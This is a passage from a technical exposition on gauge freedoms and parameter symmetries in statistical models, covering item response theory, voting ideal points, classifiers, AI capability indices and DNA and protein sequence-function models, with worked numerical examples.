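$$\Phi(z) + \frac{1 - \Phi(z)}{m}, \qquad z = \sqrt{\tau_q}\,(a_p - d_q),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Adding a constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves $z$ alone, because the constant cancels in the difference. Multiplying every ability and difficulty by a positive number $r$, and dividing every discrimination by $r^2$, also leaves $z$ alone, because the square root turns $1/r^2$ into $1/r$. A student of ability 2 who faces a question of difficulty 1 and discrimination 1 has $z = 1$ and, with four options, an 88% chance of success. The chance is the same with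 ability 102 and difficulty 101, or with ability 20, difficulty 10 and discrimination 0.01.

Together the two symmetries replace $a$ by $ra + c$, just as a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit does with temperatures. Take three students, Ann, Ben and Cat, with abilities 1, 2 and 4, and apply $r = 10$ and $c = 50$:

| Statement | Abilities 1, 2, 4 | Abilities 60, 70, 90 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
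| Cat is abler than Ben | 4 > 2 | 90 > 70 | Yes |
| The gap from Ben to Cat is twice the gap from Ann to Ben | 2 against 1 | 20 against 10 | Yes |
| Cat is twice as able as Ben | 4/2 = 2 | 90/70 ≈ 1.3 | No |
| Ben is one unit ahead of Ann | 1 | 10 | No |

A score of zero has no meaning either, since a shift can put the zero anywhere. Shifting and stretching the scale don't change whether a student's ability is above or below a question's difficulty, or the ratio of two questions' discriminations.

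On a raw exam score, zero means no correct answers and one unit is one question. But *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) points out that 80% correct on an easy paper is a different achievement from 80% on a hard one. Item response theory, the family of models to which this one belongs, separates students' abilities from the properties of the questions, and so gives up that zero and unit. The usual replacement is to give the sampled students' abilities mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which makes the scale depend on who took the test. The ability at which nobody succeeds can't serve as the zero in the standard logistic models, because it lies at minus infinity.

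Even ratios of gaps can lose their meaning if the analyst has to estimate the guessing rates. The reason, which van der Linden and Barrett (2015), in *Linking Item Response Model Parameters*, credit to Maris, is a further trade-off in the logistic model with equal discriminations. Write $A = e^{\theta}$ for a student of ability $\theta$, $B = e^{b}$ for a question of difficulty $b$, and $G = cB$, where $c$ is the question's guessing rate. The probability of success is then

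$$\frac{A + G}{A + B}.$$

Adding $k$ to every $A$ and subtracting it from every $B$ and $G$ changes neither the numerator nor the denominator. Three students with $A = 1, 2, 4$ have equally spaced abilities of 0, 0.69 and 1.39. With $k = 0.5$, the abilities become 0.41, 0.92 and 1.50, which are in the same order but no longer equally spaced. A question with $B = 4$ and a guessing rate of 25% becomes one with $B = 3.5$ and a guessing rate of 14%, and the students' chances of answering it correctly remain 40%, 50% and 62.5%. $k$ cannot be so large that any guessing rate falls below zero.

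### Left and right in voting models

Political scientists use nearly the same equation to place judges and legislators on a line from left to right. A person's position on the line is an ideal point. Bafumi, Gelman and colleagues (2005), in *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation*, model the chance that justice $j$ of the US Supreme Court votes in the conservative direction on case $k$ as

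$$\sigma\bigl(\gamma_k(\alpha_j - \beta_k)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ideal point, $\beta_k$ the position of the case and $\gamma_k$ its discrimination. An exam has an answer key, so test designers can require positive discriminations. In the voting model $\gamma_k$ may have either sign, and reversing the signs of all the $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ swaps left and right without changing the probabilities. The posterior has two mirror-image peaks, and every ideal point has a posterior mean of 0, much as the two component means of a mixture have the same posterior mean.

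Giving the ideal points mean 0 and standard deviation 1 doesn't remove the reflection, though *To Simulate or NOMINATE* (2009) reports that this rarely matters in practice for one-dimensional models of recent US Congresses. One remedy is to fix the sign of one person's ideal point. Bafumi and colleagues suggest the very conservative Antonin Scalia or the very liberal William Douglas, and warn against a centrist such as Sandra Day O'Connor. Suppose that in one of the two mirror images O'Connor's ideal point has the posterior $N(0.1,\, 0.04)$ and Scalia's is close to 1.5. Requiring O'Connor's ideal point to be positive keeps 69% of the draws from that image and 31% of the draws from the other. Scalia's posterior mean is then about 0.57, although his ideal point is close to 1.5 in one image and −1.5 in the other.

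Bafumi et al. analyzed 29 justices between 1954 and 2000, requiring those appointed by Republican presidents to be further right on average than those appointed by Democrats. The estimated party gap was 0.4 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.7. They recommend looking at a histogram of whichever quantity the constraint restricts. If the draws pile up against zero, the constraint is removing part of each mirror-image solution instead of excluding one of them. A later refit in *On the Identifiability of the Bafumi et. al. Ideal Point Model* produced both mirror images, and the paper concludes that the party constraint fails when party is not informative enough.

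They could instead have forced every $\gamma_k$ to be positive, since the data set already labels each vote as liberal or conservative, but they preferred to use the model to check the labels. Fewer than 5% of cases had a negative discrimination, which suggests a coding error or an unusual coalition in those cases.

### Fixing and linking scales

An analyst can impose the scale after fitting. Bafumi and colleagues let all the parameters drift during sampling and then normalise each draw, using the mean $\bar\alpha$ and standard deviation $s_\alpha$ of the ideal points in that draw:

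$$\alpha_j' = \frac{\alpha_j - \bar\alpha}{s_\alpha}, \qquad \beta_k' = \frac{\beta_k - \bar\alpha}{s_\alpha}, \qquad \gamma_k' = \gamma_k\, s_\alpha.$$

We must also subtract $\bar\alpha$ from the positions of the cases, because subtracting their own mean would shift cases and justices by different amounts and change the predictions. After 15,000 iterations the normalised ideal points had roughly converged, while the raw ones were much further from convergence.

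When two groups take different tests and each analysis sets its own students' abilities to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a student at 0.5 in one group need not have the same ability as a student at 0.5 in the other. Van der Linden and Barrett simulated this with two tests that shared 20 questions, each taken by 10,000 people. The second group had a higher average ability and a smaller spread. One shared question had a true difficulty of 0, but its estimated difficulty was 0.28 in the first analysis and −0.36 in the second. It looked easier in the second because those test takers were stronger.

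A linking function converts one scale into the other. For the logistic model with abilities $\theta$, discriminations $a$, difficulties $b$ and guessing rates $c$, they derive

$$\theta^* = u\theta + v, \qquad b^* = ub + v, \qquad a^* = a/u, \qquad c^* = c.$$

(The equal-discrimination trade-off above doesn't fit this pattern, because there the new guessing rate depends on the old difficulty.) One shared question is enough to find both constants, because its two discriminations give $u$ and its two difficulties then give $v$. Two shared test takers of different ability are also enough, but one is not, because a single pair of abilities gives one equation for two unknowns. In the simulation, weighting the shared questions by their precision gave $u = 1.226$ and $v = -0.684$. These turn 0.28 into −0.34, close to the −0.36 of the second analysis. Without shared questions or test takers, the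 two scales could shift and stretch independently, and only an outside assumption about the groups could connect them.

Linking also assumes that a shared question is equally hard for both groups, which may not be true of a translated question. If every question can have a separate difficulty in each country, the model gains a new symmetry, because adding the same constant to all the abilities and difficulties in one country leaves the predictions unchanged. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), on country rankings in school assessments, shows that these country-by-country shifts remain after the standard constraints have fixed the overall location and scale. Such a shift can move one country past another, so even the ranking of countries depends on a further assumption about which differences count as bias.

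To compare groups, modellers usually assume that one question, the anchor, works the same way in every group. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) gives an example in which choosing a different anchor raises one group's mean ability by 0.8 while the distribution of answers stays identical. The data determine how much more one question favours a group than another question does, but not whether the group is abler or the whole test is uniformly easier for it.

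### Classifiers and rankings

Any model that only compares scores has a translation symmetry. Chess-style ratings are a familiar case: if the chance of winning depends on the difference between two ratings, adding 100 points to everybody changes no forecast. A softmax classifier, the standard final step of many machine-learning systems, gives class $k$ the probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{w_k^\top x}}{\sum_j e^{w_j^\top x}}$$

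for an input $x$, where $w_k$ is the class's weight vector. Adding a vector $v$ to every $w_k$ multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $e^{v^\top x}$, which cancels. The multinomial probit classifier, the noisy-score classifier from the first section, has the same symmetry, because a common shift doesn't change which score is highest.

This makes single weights easy to misread. Giving a feature weight 2 for cats and 3 for dogs produces the same classifier as giving it weights −1 and 0. In both versions, a larger value of the feature makes "cat" less likely, even though the cat weight is positive in the first. Setting one class's weights to zero fixes the gauge, and every other weight is then measured relative to that class.

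### Finding symmetries automatically

Specialists know the symmetries of common models, but someone who writes a new model may not notice the ones it has. Nishihara and colleagues built a detector for Infer.NET, a Microsoft system in which users write a model as a program and the software does the inference. The detector works on the model's factor graph, which connects variables to factors, the individual pieces of the formula, such as "$c$ is the sum of $a$ and $b$". It ignores the priors and looks for local symmetries, which are changes that preserve every remaining factor separately (up to a constant). This makes the search easy, because each type of factor can have a short list of the changes that preserve it.

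For scalings, the detector multiplies each variable $\theta_n$ by $e^{d_n}$ and solves for the exponents $d_n$. For sign flips, it multiplies each variable by $(-1)^{s_n}$, where $s_n$ is 0 or 1, and for translations, it adds $t_n$.

| Factor | Scaling | Sign flip (modulo 2) | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = a + b$ | $d_a = d_b = d_c$ | $s_a = s_b = s_c$ | $t_c = t_a + t_b$ |
| $c = ab$ | $d_c = d_a + d_b$ | $s_c = s_a + s_b$ | $t_c = t_a b + t_b a$, with $t_a t_b = 0$ |
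| $x \sim N(\mu, v)$ | $d_x = d_\mu = \tfrac12 d_v$ | $s_x = s_\mu$, $s_v = 0$ | $t_x = t_\mu$, $t_v = 0$ |
| $x \ge 0$ | no constraint | $s_x = 0$ | $t_x = 0$ |

An observed variable must not change, so its entry is zero. If a factor has no annotation, the detector treats every variable attached to it as fixed. This can make the detector miss a symmetry but never report a false one.

Their worked example has five variables, with $\theta_3 = \theta_1 + \theta_2$ and $\theta_5 = \theta_3\theta_4$, and only $\theta_5$ is observed. The sum requires $d_1 = d_3$ and $d_2 = d_3$, the product requires $d_3 + d_4 = d_5$, and the observation requires $d_5 = 0$. The coefficients of these four equations form a matrix with one column for each variable:

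| Equation | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | $d_3$ | $d_4$ | $d_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d_1 - d_3 = 0$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| $d_2 - d_3 = 0$ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| $d_3 + d_4 - d_5 = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $d_5 = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scaling symmetries are the null space of the matrix, the set of vectors it sends to zero, which we can find by Gaussian elimination. With four independent equations and five unknowns, the null space has one dimension, spanned by $(1, 1, 1, -1, 0)$. So we can multiply the first three variables by $r$ if we divide the fourth by $r$. For example, taking $r = 2$ turns $(1, 2, 3, 4, 12)$ into $(2, 4, 6, 2, 12)$, and both equations still hold.

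Sign flips use the same equations modulo 2, where $1 + 1 = 0$. The only solution besides doing nothing is $(1, 1, 1, 1, 0)$, which turns the example into $(-1, -2, -3, -4, 12)$. The translation rules also allow $\theta_1$ to increase by any amount if $\theta_2$ decreases by the same amount, as in the thermometer model. Translations are harder in general because the size of a shift may depend on variables that stay fixed. Under the product rule, for example, shifting $a$ by $t_a$ shifts $c$ by $t_a b$. The condition $t_a t_b = 0$ is also nonlinear, so the detector has to solve several linear systems, one for each choice of which factor in a product stays fixed.

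Permutations need another method because swapping two variables can map one factor onto another instead of preserving each separately. The detector labels every factor with its type and every connection with its role, then searches for graph automorphisms, which are rearrangements that map the labelled graph onto itself. In the example, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ can swap because both are terms of the same sum, but $\theta_3$ and $\theta_4$ cannot, although both enter the same product, because only $\theta_3$ is also the result of a sum. When the paper appeared, no known algorithm was guaranteed to solve this problem in polynomial time, but existing programs were fast on almost all graphs. The labels encode no algebra beyond the symmetry of each factor, so the detector detects that the terms of a three-way sum are interchangeable but misses this if the program writes the sum as $(a + b) +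 c$.

Large models would produce huge graphs, so the detector treats an array of similar variables, such as the abilities of all students, as one variable. The detector's running time therefore doesn't grow with the amount of data.

### What the detector found and missed

The exam model is a good test because the answer is easy to check by hand. For scaling, the subtraction requires $a$, $d$ and $t$ to have the same exponent. The noise factor requires $t'$ to have that exponent too, and $1/\tau$ to have twice that exponent. The condition $t' \ge 0$ adds no further constraint, so the symmetry multiplies $a$, $d$, $t$ and $t'$ by $r$ and divides $\tau$ by $r^2$. For sign flips, the same condition forces every exponent to zero, so swapping high and low ability is not a symmetry. For translations, it keeps $t'$ and $t$ fixed, so abilities and difficulties can only shift together by the same amount.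 Nishihara and colleagues report these results, and they also report that the detector found every symmetry in a neural network, a topic model and a mixture of normal distributions.

The factor rules also explain why the multinomial probit classifier gains symmetries when the program treats its noise terms as separate unknowns. If the noisy score is $s' \sim N(s, 1)$, the variance is a fixed number, so the scaling rule sets every exponent to zero. If the score is instead $s' = s + u$ with the prior $u \sim N(0, 1)$, the detector ignores that prior, which was the only factor that fixed the size of the noise. Each class's weights can then even shift by their own vector, because the noise terms can offset the shift.

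The detector did worse on a model of film ratings, in which a user's affinity for an item is a user bias plus an item bias plus a sum of products of hidden features. It found the shift between the two kinds of bias, but missed shifts of the hidden features that the biases can compensate for. It missed them because of the shortcut with arrays, since the sum combines different elements of the same array. Dropping the shortcut's constraint would recover the missing shifts, but also produce some false ones that someone would have to remove. The detector also found scalings, flips and permutations of the features, but missed the general matrix transformations that include them.

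A search limited to local symmetries cannot find some rotations. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are independent $N(0, v)$ variables and we observe the point $(X, Y)$ after a rotation by an unknown angle. Rotating $(X, Y)$ by some amount and reducing the angle by the same amount gives the same observation. The probability of the pair is unchanged, since it depends only on $X^2 + Y^2$, but the separate factors for $X$ and $Y$ both change. The paper gives no algorithm for such cases, which it says are probably less common.

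Similar tools exist for differential equations, which biologists use to model infections and gene networks. *Polynomial Time Nondimensionalisation of Ordinary Differential Equations via their Lie Point Symmetries* had already used Gaussian elimination to find scalings and translations in such systems. Castro and de Boer (2020), in *Testing structural identifiability by a simple scaling method*, proposed a simpler test that looks only for scalings. In reply, Villaverde and Massonis (2021), in *On testing structural identifiability by a simple scaling method*, showed that the test can misclassify a model as identifiable when the model has another kind of symmetry. In the thermometer model, for example, the observed sum rules out any scaling, but the two parameters are still unidentified. Castro and de Boer (2021), in *The limitations, dangers, and benefits of simple methods for testing identifiability*,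 accepted the criticism but defended the test as simple and widely applicable. That seems right if users treat any symmetry the test finds as real but consider the result inconclusive when it finds none.

More general tools take far more computation. *Practical indistinguishability in a gene regulatory network inference problem, a case study* used the program STRIKE-GOLDD to find a scaling symmetry in a family of gene-network models, and removed it by measuring protein levels relative to the translation rate. A second program confirmed that thousands of the models were identifiable, but its analysis of many of the most nonlinear ones did not finish within 24 hours on a computing cluster.

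### Scoring AI systems like students

The exam model now also ranks AI systems, with the systems as students and benchmarks, standard sets of test problems, as questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted

$$\text{score} = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\bigr)$$

to 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, where $C_m$ is a model's capability, $D_b$ a benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. They name both the shift and the rescaling, and remove them by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, difficulty 0 and slope 1. On this scale GPT-5 at its high setting scores 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81.

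The research group Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. In the 2025 data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 at its high setting has 149.63. It would therefore be 46% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the WinoGrande scale and 15% more capable on the index. Neither percentage means anything. Matching the two scales at these two models gives the conversion $87.7 + 23.37\,C$, which can be checked on others:

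| Model | WinoGrande scale | Converted | Published index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 1.40 | 120.4 | 119.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.67 | 126.7 | 126.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.5 | 136.5 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 146.4 | 145.9 |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 146.4 | 144.3 |

Most of the apparent difference between the two sets of numbers came from convention. The remaining differences, such as the two points for o3, must come from the different data and fitting methods.

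The choice of anchors also affects the reported uncertainty. In the current index, the two anchor models have no uncertainty interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the anchors, would have an interval if different anchors were used. Fixing the scale also doesn't guarantee fast computation. The current fit makes the difficulties sum to zero and the slopes multiply to one, but capability, difficulty and slope remain strongly correlated, so Epoch AI still needed about 12,000 draws per chain with default settings. Estimating those correlations in a short pilot run reduced this to 1,000.

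Epoch AI describes an index value on its own as "an abstract number" and converts it into expected benchmark scores, which don't change when the scale is shifted or stretched. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, so moving from 140 to 150 on the index raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Ho and colleagues also tie their scale to an outside quantity, how long people take to do the tasks an AI model can complete. They estimated that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, a figure that depends on WinoGrande. The matching growth in task length, a factor of about 7.6 a year, does not depend on it.

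This all assumes that one number can describe a model. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Shifting or stretching the scale cannot remove such a pattern. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human test takers and keeps the same two anchor models. It calls a single axis for people and AI "arguably quite objectionable", since some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, and therefore also fits a version with four separate abilities.

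## Models of DNA and protein sequences: adding constants that cancel

A single experiment can now measure the activity of hundreds of thousands of variants of a DNA or protein sequence, such as how strongly each protein variant binds its target. Biologists use the results to fit models that predict activity from the letters of the sequence (the four bases in DNA or the 20 amino acids in a protein). Like the exam model, these models have translation symmetries, but one model can have hundreds or even millions of independent ones.

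The additive model has a constant plus one effect for each letter at each position:

$$f(s) = \theta_0 + \sum_l \theta_l(s_l),$$

where $s_l$ is the letter at position $l$. Every DNA sequence has exactly one of A, C, G and T at position 3, so adding 5 to all four effects there raises every prediction by 5. Subtracting 5 from the constant, or from all four effects at position 7, cancels the change. DNA of length 10 needs $1 + 4 \times 10 = 41$ parameters and has 10 of these gauge freedoms, one per position. The predictions therefore determine only 31 independent combinations of the parameters.

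The pairwise model adds an effect $\theta_{lm}(s_l, s_m)$ for each pair of letters at each pair of positions, to capture interactions, which biologists call epistasis. There are 45 pairs of positions with 16 letter combinations each, so the total rises to 761 parameters. We can add 5 to the pair effects of A at position 3 with every letter at position 7, and subtract 5 from the single-letter effect of A at position 3, without changing any prediction. Each pair of positions allows eight such shifts, one per letter at either position. One of the eight follows from the other seven and the additive shifts, which leaves $10 + 45 \times 7 = 325$ gauge freedoms.

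These extra freedoms also make fewer quantities invariant. In the additive model, the difference between the effects of A and C at one position is the same in every equivalent setting. In the pairwise model it isn't, because the shift just described changes the effect of A and leaves that of C alone. The double difference

$$\theta_{lm}(a, b) - \theta_{lm}(a', b) - \theta_{lm}(a, b') + \theta_{lm}(a', b')$$

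is still invariant. It measures how much a change of letter at one position alters the effect of a change at the other.

### The same letter under different conventions

Posfai and colleagues compare several conventions for choosing one setting. In the zero-sum gauge, the effects at each position sum to zero. In the wild-type gauge, every letter of a chosen reference sequence, usually the natural one, has effect zero. The less common maximum gauge gives effect zero to the best letter at each position. Suppose that a sequence has only one position, and that its activity is 1 with A, 2 with C, 7 with G and 2 with T:

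| Convention | Constant | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 3 | −2 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| Wild-type, reference A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Maximum | 7 | −6 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Hierarchical, half A and half G | 4 | −3 | −2 | 3 | −2 |

C looks helpful in the second row and harmful in the others, though the predictions are identical. In all four rows, G is 5 above C, and C equals T.

The last row belongs to a family that includes the first two. To define a hierarchical gauge, the analyst chooses a probability $p_l(c)$ for each letter $c$ at each position, and requires that

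$$\sum_c p_l(c)\,\theta_l(c) = 0, \qquad \sum_c p_l(c)\,\theta_{lm}(c, d) = 0 \ \text{ for every letter } d,$$

with the matching condition for sums over $d$. The constant is then the average activity of sequences drawn from $p$, and $\theta_l(c)$ is the average effect of putting $c$ at position $l$ of such a sequence. A pair effect is whatever the two letters add beyond their separate average effects. Equal probabilities give the zero-sum gauge, and putting all the probability on one sequence gives the wild-type gauge. So an effect in any of these gauges does have a definite meaning, provided that the analyst says which sequences it averages over.

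The convention matters when software ranks interactions by their size. *Fast pseudolikelihood maximization for direct-coupling analysis of protein structure* (Ekeberg, Hartonen and Aurell, 2014) uses the sequences of many related proteins to predict which positions of a folded protein touch. Its model gives each sequence a probability proportional to the exponential of a sum of single-letter and pair effects. The method then scores each pair of positions based on the sum of its squared pair effects.

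A pair effect that depends only on the letter at one of the two positions is not an interaction, but the sum of squares can still be large. Ekeberg and colleagues therefore convert to the zero-sum gauge, which moves as much as possible into the single-letter effects and gives the smallest sum of squares of any gauge. In tests on 148 protein families, nearly all of the 100 highest-scoring pairs were real contacts in many families, but in a few only 10% to 30% were.

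### What different gauges show about protein GB1

Posfai and colleagues applied these conventions to GB1, a protein domain that binds the antibody immunoglobulin G. An earlier experiment had measured binding for nearly all of the $20^4 = 160{,}000$ amino-acid combinations at four positions. Posfai and colleagues fitted a pairwise model to these data, with 1 constant, 80 single-letter effects and 2,400 pair effects, and obtained an $R^2$ of 0.82. The model has 2,481 parameters, and 238 of them are redundant by the counting rule above. Scores are base-2 logarithms of enrichment relative to the natural sequence, so a score of −1 means half the natural enrichment.

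In the zero-sum gauge, the constant was −4.68, the average score over all sequences. The natural sequence scored −0.21, which is 4.47 higher. Single-letter effects account for 2.32 of that difference and pair effects for the other 2.15. So nearly half of the natural sequence's advantage over the average comes from pair effects, even in the gauge that attributes as little variance as possible to them across all sequences.

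Other gauges describe particular groups of good binders. One group has leucine or phenylalanine at position 41 and glycine at position 54. In the gauge that averages over this group, switching to other amino acids lowers the score by an average of 3.39 at position 41 and 3.75 at position 54. The two losses would add up to 7.14, but the pair effects average +2.85, so changing both positions lowers the score by about 4.29. The first mutation already destroys most of the binding, so the second has little left to damage.

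They also made simpler, additive models by deleting all the pair effects after fixing the gauge. Unlike fixing the gauge, deleting parameters changes the predictions, and the size of the change depends on the gauge. For each group, the additive model from that group's own gauge was far more accurate than the one from the zero-sum gauge, which was the best additive model for sequences drawn at random.

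The choice of description also underlies a dispute about how complicated proteins are. *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (Park, Metzger and Thornton) reanalysed 20 protein data sets with a "reference-free" method and concluded that proteins have less epistasis than earlier work suggested. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* (Dupic, Phillips and Desai, 2024) replies that this method is exactly equivalent to the least-squares fits behind many of the original analyses, so the predictions are identical and only the interpretation of the parameters differs. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor*, which supports the reference-free approach, argues that effects measured from one reference sequence are accurate near that sequence but not elsewhere, and are very sensitive to experimental error.

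A small example shows how the two sides can describe the same predictions differently. Suppose that each of two positions can hold one of two letters, and that the activity is 1 if both letters are mutated and 0 otherwise. With the unmutated sequence as reference, each single mutation has effect 0 and the pair has effect 1, so all the activity comes from epistasis. If effects are instead averaged over all four sequences, single-letter effects explain two thirds of the variance. The amount of epistasis is therefore well defined only for a stated set of sequences. The separate warning about experimental error applies to effects computed from a few measurements around the reference, not to a least-squares fit of all the data that is later rewritten in the wild-type gauge.

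### GaugeFixer

An analyst can convert fitted parameters to any of these linear gauges by multiplying them by a matrix. With $M$ parameters the matrix has $M^2$ entries, which makes the method impractical above about 10,000 parameters. The program in *Gaugefixer* (Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney, 2026) gets the same result without building the matrix. For a hierarchical gauge, it takes one position at a time, subtracts the parameters' weighted average over the letters there, and adds that average to the matching parameter that ignores the position. For a model with interactions of every order, the time grows roughly as $M \log M$ and the memory as $M$. The program converts models with millions of parameters in seconds.

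Martí-Gómez and colleagues use the example of a stretch of nine bases that helps bacteria start making a protein. The full model, with interactions among up to nine positions, has $5^9 = 1{,}953{,}125$ parameters, but there are only $4^9 = 262{,}144$ possible sequences, so 87% of the parameters are redundant. The conversion matrix would take about 30 terabytes to store as ordinary 8-byte numbers. They used five gauges, each fixing the motif AGGAG at a different distance from the gene's start and averaging over the other bases. Average activity was highest when the motif began 12 or 11 bases before the start, and much lower when it began 9 bases before. Mutations within the motif had similar effects at all five distances, though the effects were smaller at the shortest and longest distances.

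GaugeFixer doesn't fit models, and it works directly only on linear ones. To use it on a neural network, the analyst must first compute the network's prediction for every possible sequence, which is feasible only for short sequences. GaugeFixer is still useful after fitting with a standard L2 penalty, because the penalty selects a different gauge from the zero-sum or wild-type gauge that researchers usually want.

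### Why a symmetric description has redundant parameters

Physicists accept gauge freedoms in electromagnetism because they make the equations simpler. Electric and magnetic fields are measurable, but they change in complicated ways between observers moving at different speeds. Writing the theory with a quantity called the four-potential makes the theory's symmetry obvious, although measurements don't determine the four-potential uniquely. *Symmetry, gauge freedoms, and the interpretability of sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, McCandlish and Kinney, 2025) shows that gauge freedoms in sequence models have a similar origin.

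The symmetry here is relabelling the letters at a position, for example swapping the names A and C at position 3. Relabelling doesn't change the number of positions where two sequences differ. In the additive model, this example swaps $\theta_3(A)$ and $\theta_3(C)$, so each parameter value moves with its letter.

The proof splits the parameters into the smallest pieces that relabelling cannot mix with one another. The four effects at a position split into their common level, which relabelling leaves alone, and a three-dimensional piece for the differences between letters. Posfai and colleagues prove that two pieces that respond to relabelling in the same way always correspond to the same information about the sequence, up to a constant factor. The model needs only one copy of each, and the extra copies are the gauge freedoms. For the pairwise model of 10 bases, this gives the same total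 as before:

| Piece | Dimensions | Copies | Redundant dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common level | 1 | 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 | 55 |
| Letter differences, for each of 10 positions | 3 | 10 | 10 × 9 × 3 = 270 |
| Pure interaction, for each of 45 pairs | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 325 |

### Unique values or one parameter per letter

Some researchers prefer models without gauge freedoms. A simplex model uses one number fewer than there are letters at each position. With an alphabet of A, B and C, the effects could be $\theta_1$ for A, $\theta_2$ for B and $-\theta_1 - \theta_2$ for C. The predictions determine both numbers, but C has no parameter of its own, and swapping the names A and C turns $\theta_1$ into $-\theta_1 - \theta_2$. (The paper prints a different rule for this swap, which is the rule for the sequence features that the parameters multiply.)

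Posfai and colleagues conclude that two kinds of interpretability conflict. In the first, the predictions determine every parameter's value. In the second, every parameter is the effect of a particular letter or combination of letters, and relabelling only permutes the parameters. Each parameter in the second kind of model multiplies an indicator, which is 1 if the sequence has that letter or combination and 0 if it doesn't. The indicators form families, and relabelling turns the members of a family into one another.

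The conflict is easy to check for any model with two or more families. Relabelling can turn any sequence into any other without changing the sum of all the indicators in a family, so that sum is the same for every sequence. We can therefore raise all the parameters in one family and lower all those in another so that the changes cancel, which is a gauge freedom.

The result is only partly proved for models with a single family. A model of one position with no separate constant has a parameter for each letter and no redundancy, but it doesn't separate the effects of letters that occur together, which is what people build such models to do. Every less trivial single-family model that Posfai and colleagues examined either had gauge freedoms or was equivalent to one of the trivial models. They conjecture that this always holds.

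The conflict applies only to models without added constraints. The zero-sum convention gives every letter a uniquely determined number and treats all letters alike, so relabelling the letters only permutes the numbers. Each number measures a letter's effect relative to an average, not its effect in isolation. Useful models can also give up the symmetry, for example by including parameters only for mutations away from one reference sequence, or by using physical properties such as amino acid chemistry or DNA shape.

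### When the measurement is a nonlinear readout

Measurements often level off at very low and very high activity. Tareen, Kooshkbaghi and colleagues (2022), in *MAVE-NN*, therefore pass a latent trait $\phi(s)$, such as the output of an additive model, through a nonlinear function $g$, and fit both together. This adds two freedoms, because

$$g(\phi) = \tilde g\!\left(\frac{\phi - a}{b}\right) \quad \text{if} \quad \tilde g(x) = g(a + bx).$$

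We can shift or stretch the latent trait, like the ability scale in a test, without changing the model's predictions, as long as $g$ changes to compensate. These two freedoms bring the additive model's total for 10 bases from 10 to 12. MAVE-NN, the software the paper introduces, removes them by giving the trait mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data.

Kinney and Atwal named such directions diffeomorphic modes in *Parametric inference in the large data limit using maximally informative models* (2012). If the readout is unknown, a change to the trait that depends only on the trait's current value cannot be detected from the data. For an additive trait, the only such changes are normally shifts and stretches, because after a nonlinear change the trait would no longer be a sum of letter effects.

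That argument works only if some sequences have more than one mutation. If every variant has just one, no two effects combine, and an unknown curve can distort each effect separately. Tareen and colleagues tested how many double mutants are enough, using another GB1 data set, which has 1,045 single and 530,737 double mutants. All the single mutants plus about 500 randomly chosen double mutants were enough to recover the curve's shape.

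Knowing part of the mechanism can also remove these freedoms. Atwal and Kinney, in *Learning quantitative sequence-function relationships from massively parallel experiments* (2015), discuss a stretch of bacterial DNA where two proteins bind, the enzyme RNA polymerase and its helper CRP. Each binding energy is an additive function of the sequence. Fitted separately with an unknown readout, the polymerase energy $P$ and the CRP energy $Q$ each have an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, which makes four freedoms. A physical model combines them into the transcription rate $R$, with maximum $R_{\max}$ and an interaction energy $\gamma$ between the proteins. Their formula rearranges to

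$$\frac{R}{R_{\max} - R} = e^{-P}\,\frac{1 + e^{-Q - \gamma}}{1 + e^{-Q}}.$$

Adding a constant to $P$ multiplies the right-hand side by the same factor for every sequence, so the sequences keep their order and an unknown readout can absorb the change. The readout cannot absorb the other three changes, so the data determine the zero of $Q$ and the units of both energies. The zero of $P$ remains arbitrary, as does $R_{\max}$. When Tareen and colleagues refitted the model, they estimated the interaction energy at −2.598 kilocalories per mole, with a standard error of 0.018.

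## Factor analysis: rotating the factors

The exam-scoring models gave each student one ability, whereas factor analysis allows several. Psychologists developed it to find out what mental tests measure. It explains the correlations among many measurements by a few latent variables, called factors. If there are two or more factors, we can mix them into new ones without changing any of the model's predictions.

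### Two sets of abilities behind four tests

The model for one person's $p$ scores, measured from their averages, is

$$x = Lf + e, \qquad f \sim N(0, I), \qquad e \sim N(0, \Psi).$$

Here $f$ holds the person's values on $q$ independent factors, each with variance 1. The $p \times q$ matrix $L$ holds the loadings, which measure how strongly each score depends on each factor. The noise $e$ has a separate variance for each test, so $\Psi$ is diagonal. The scores then have a normal distribution with mean zero, and their covariance $LL^\top + \Psi$ determines that distribution completely. For any rotation or reflection matrix $R$,

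$$(LR)(LR)^\top + \Psi = L R R^\top L^\top + \Psi = LL^\top + \Psi.$$

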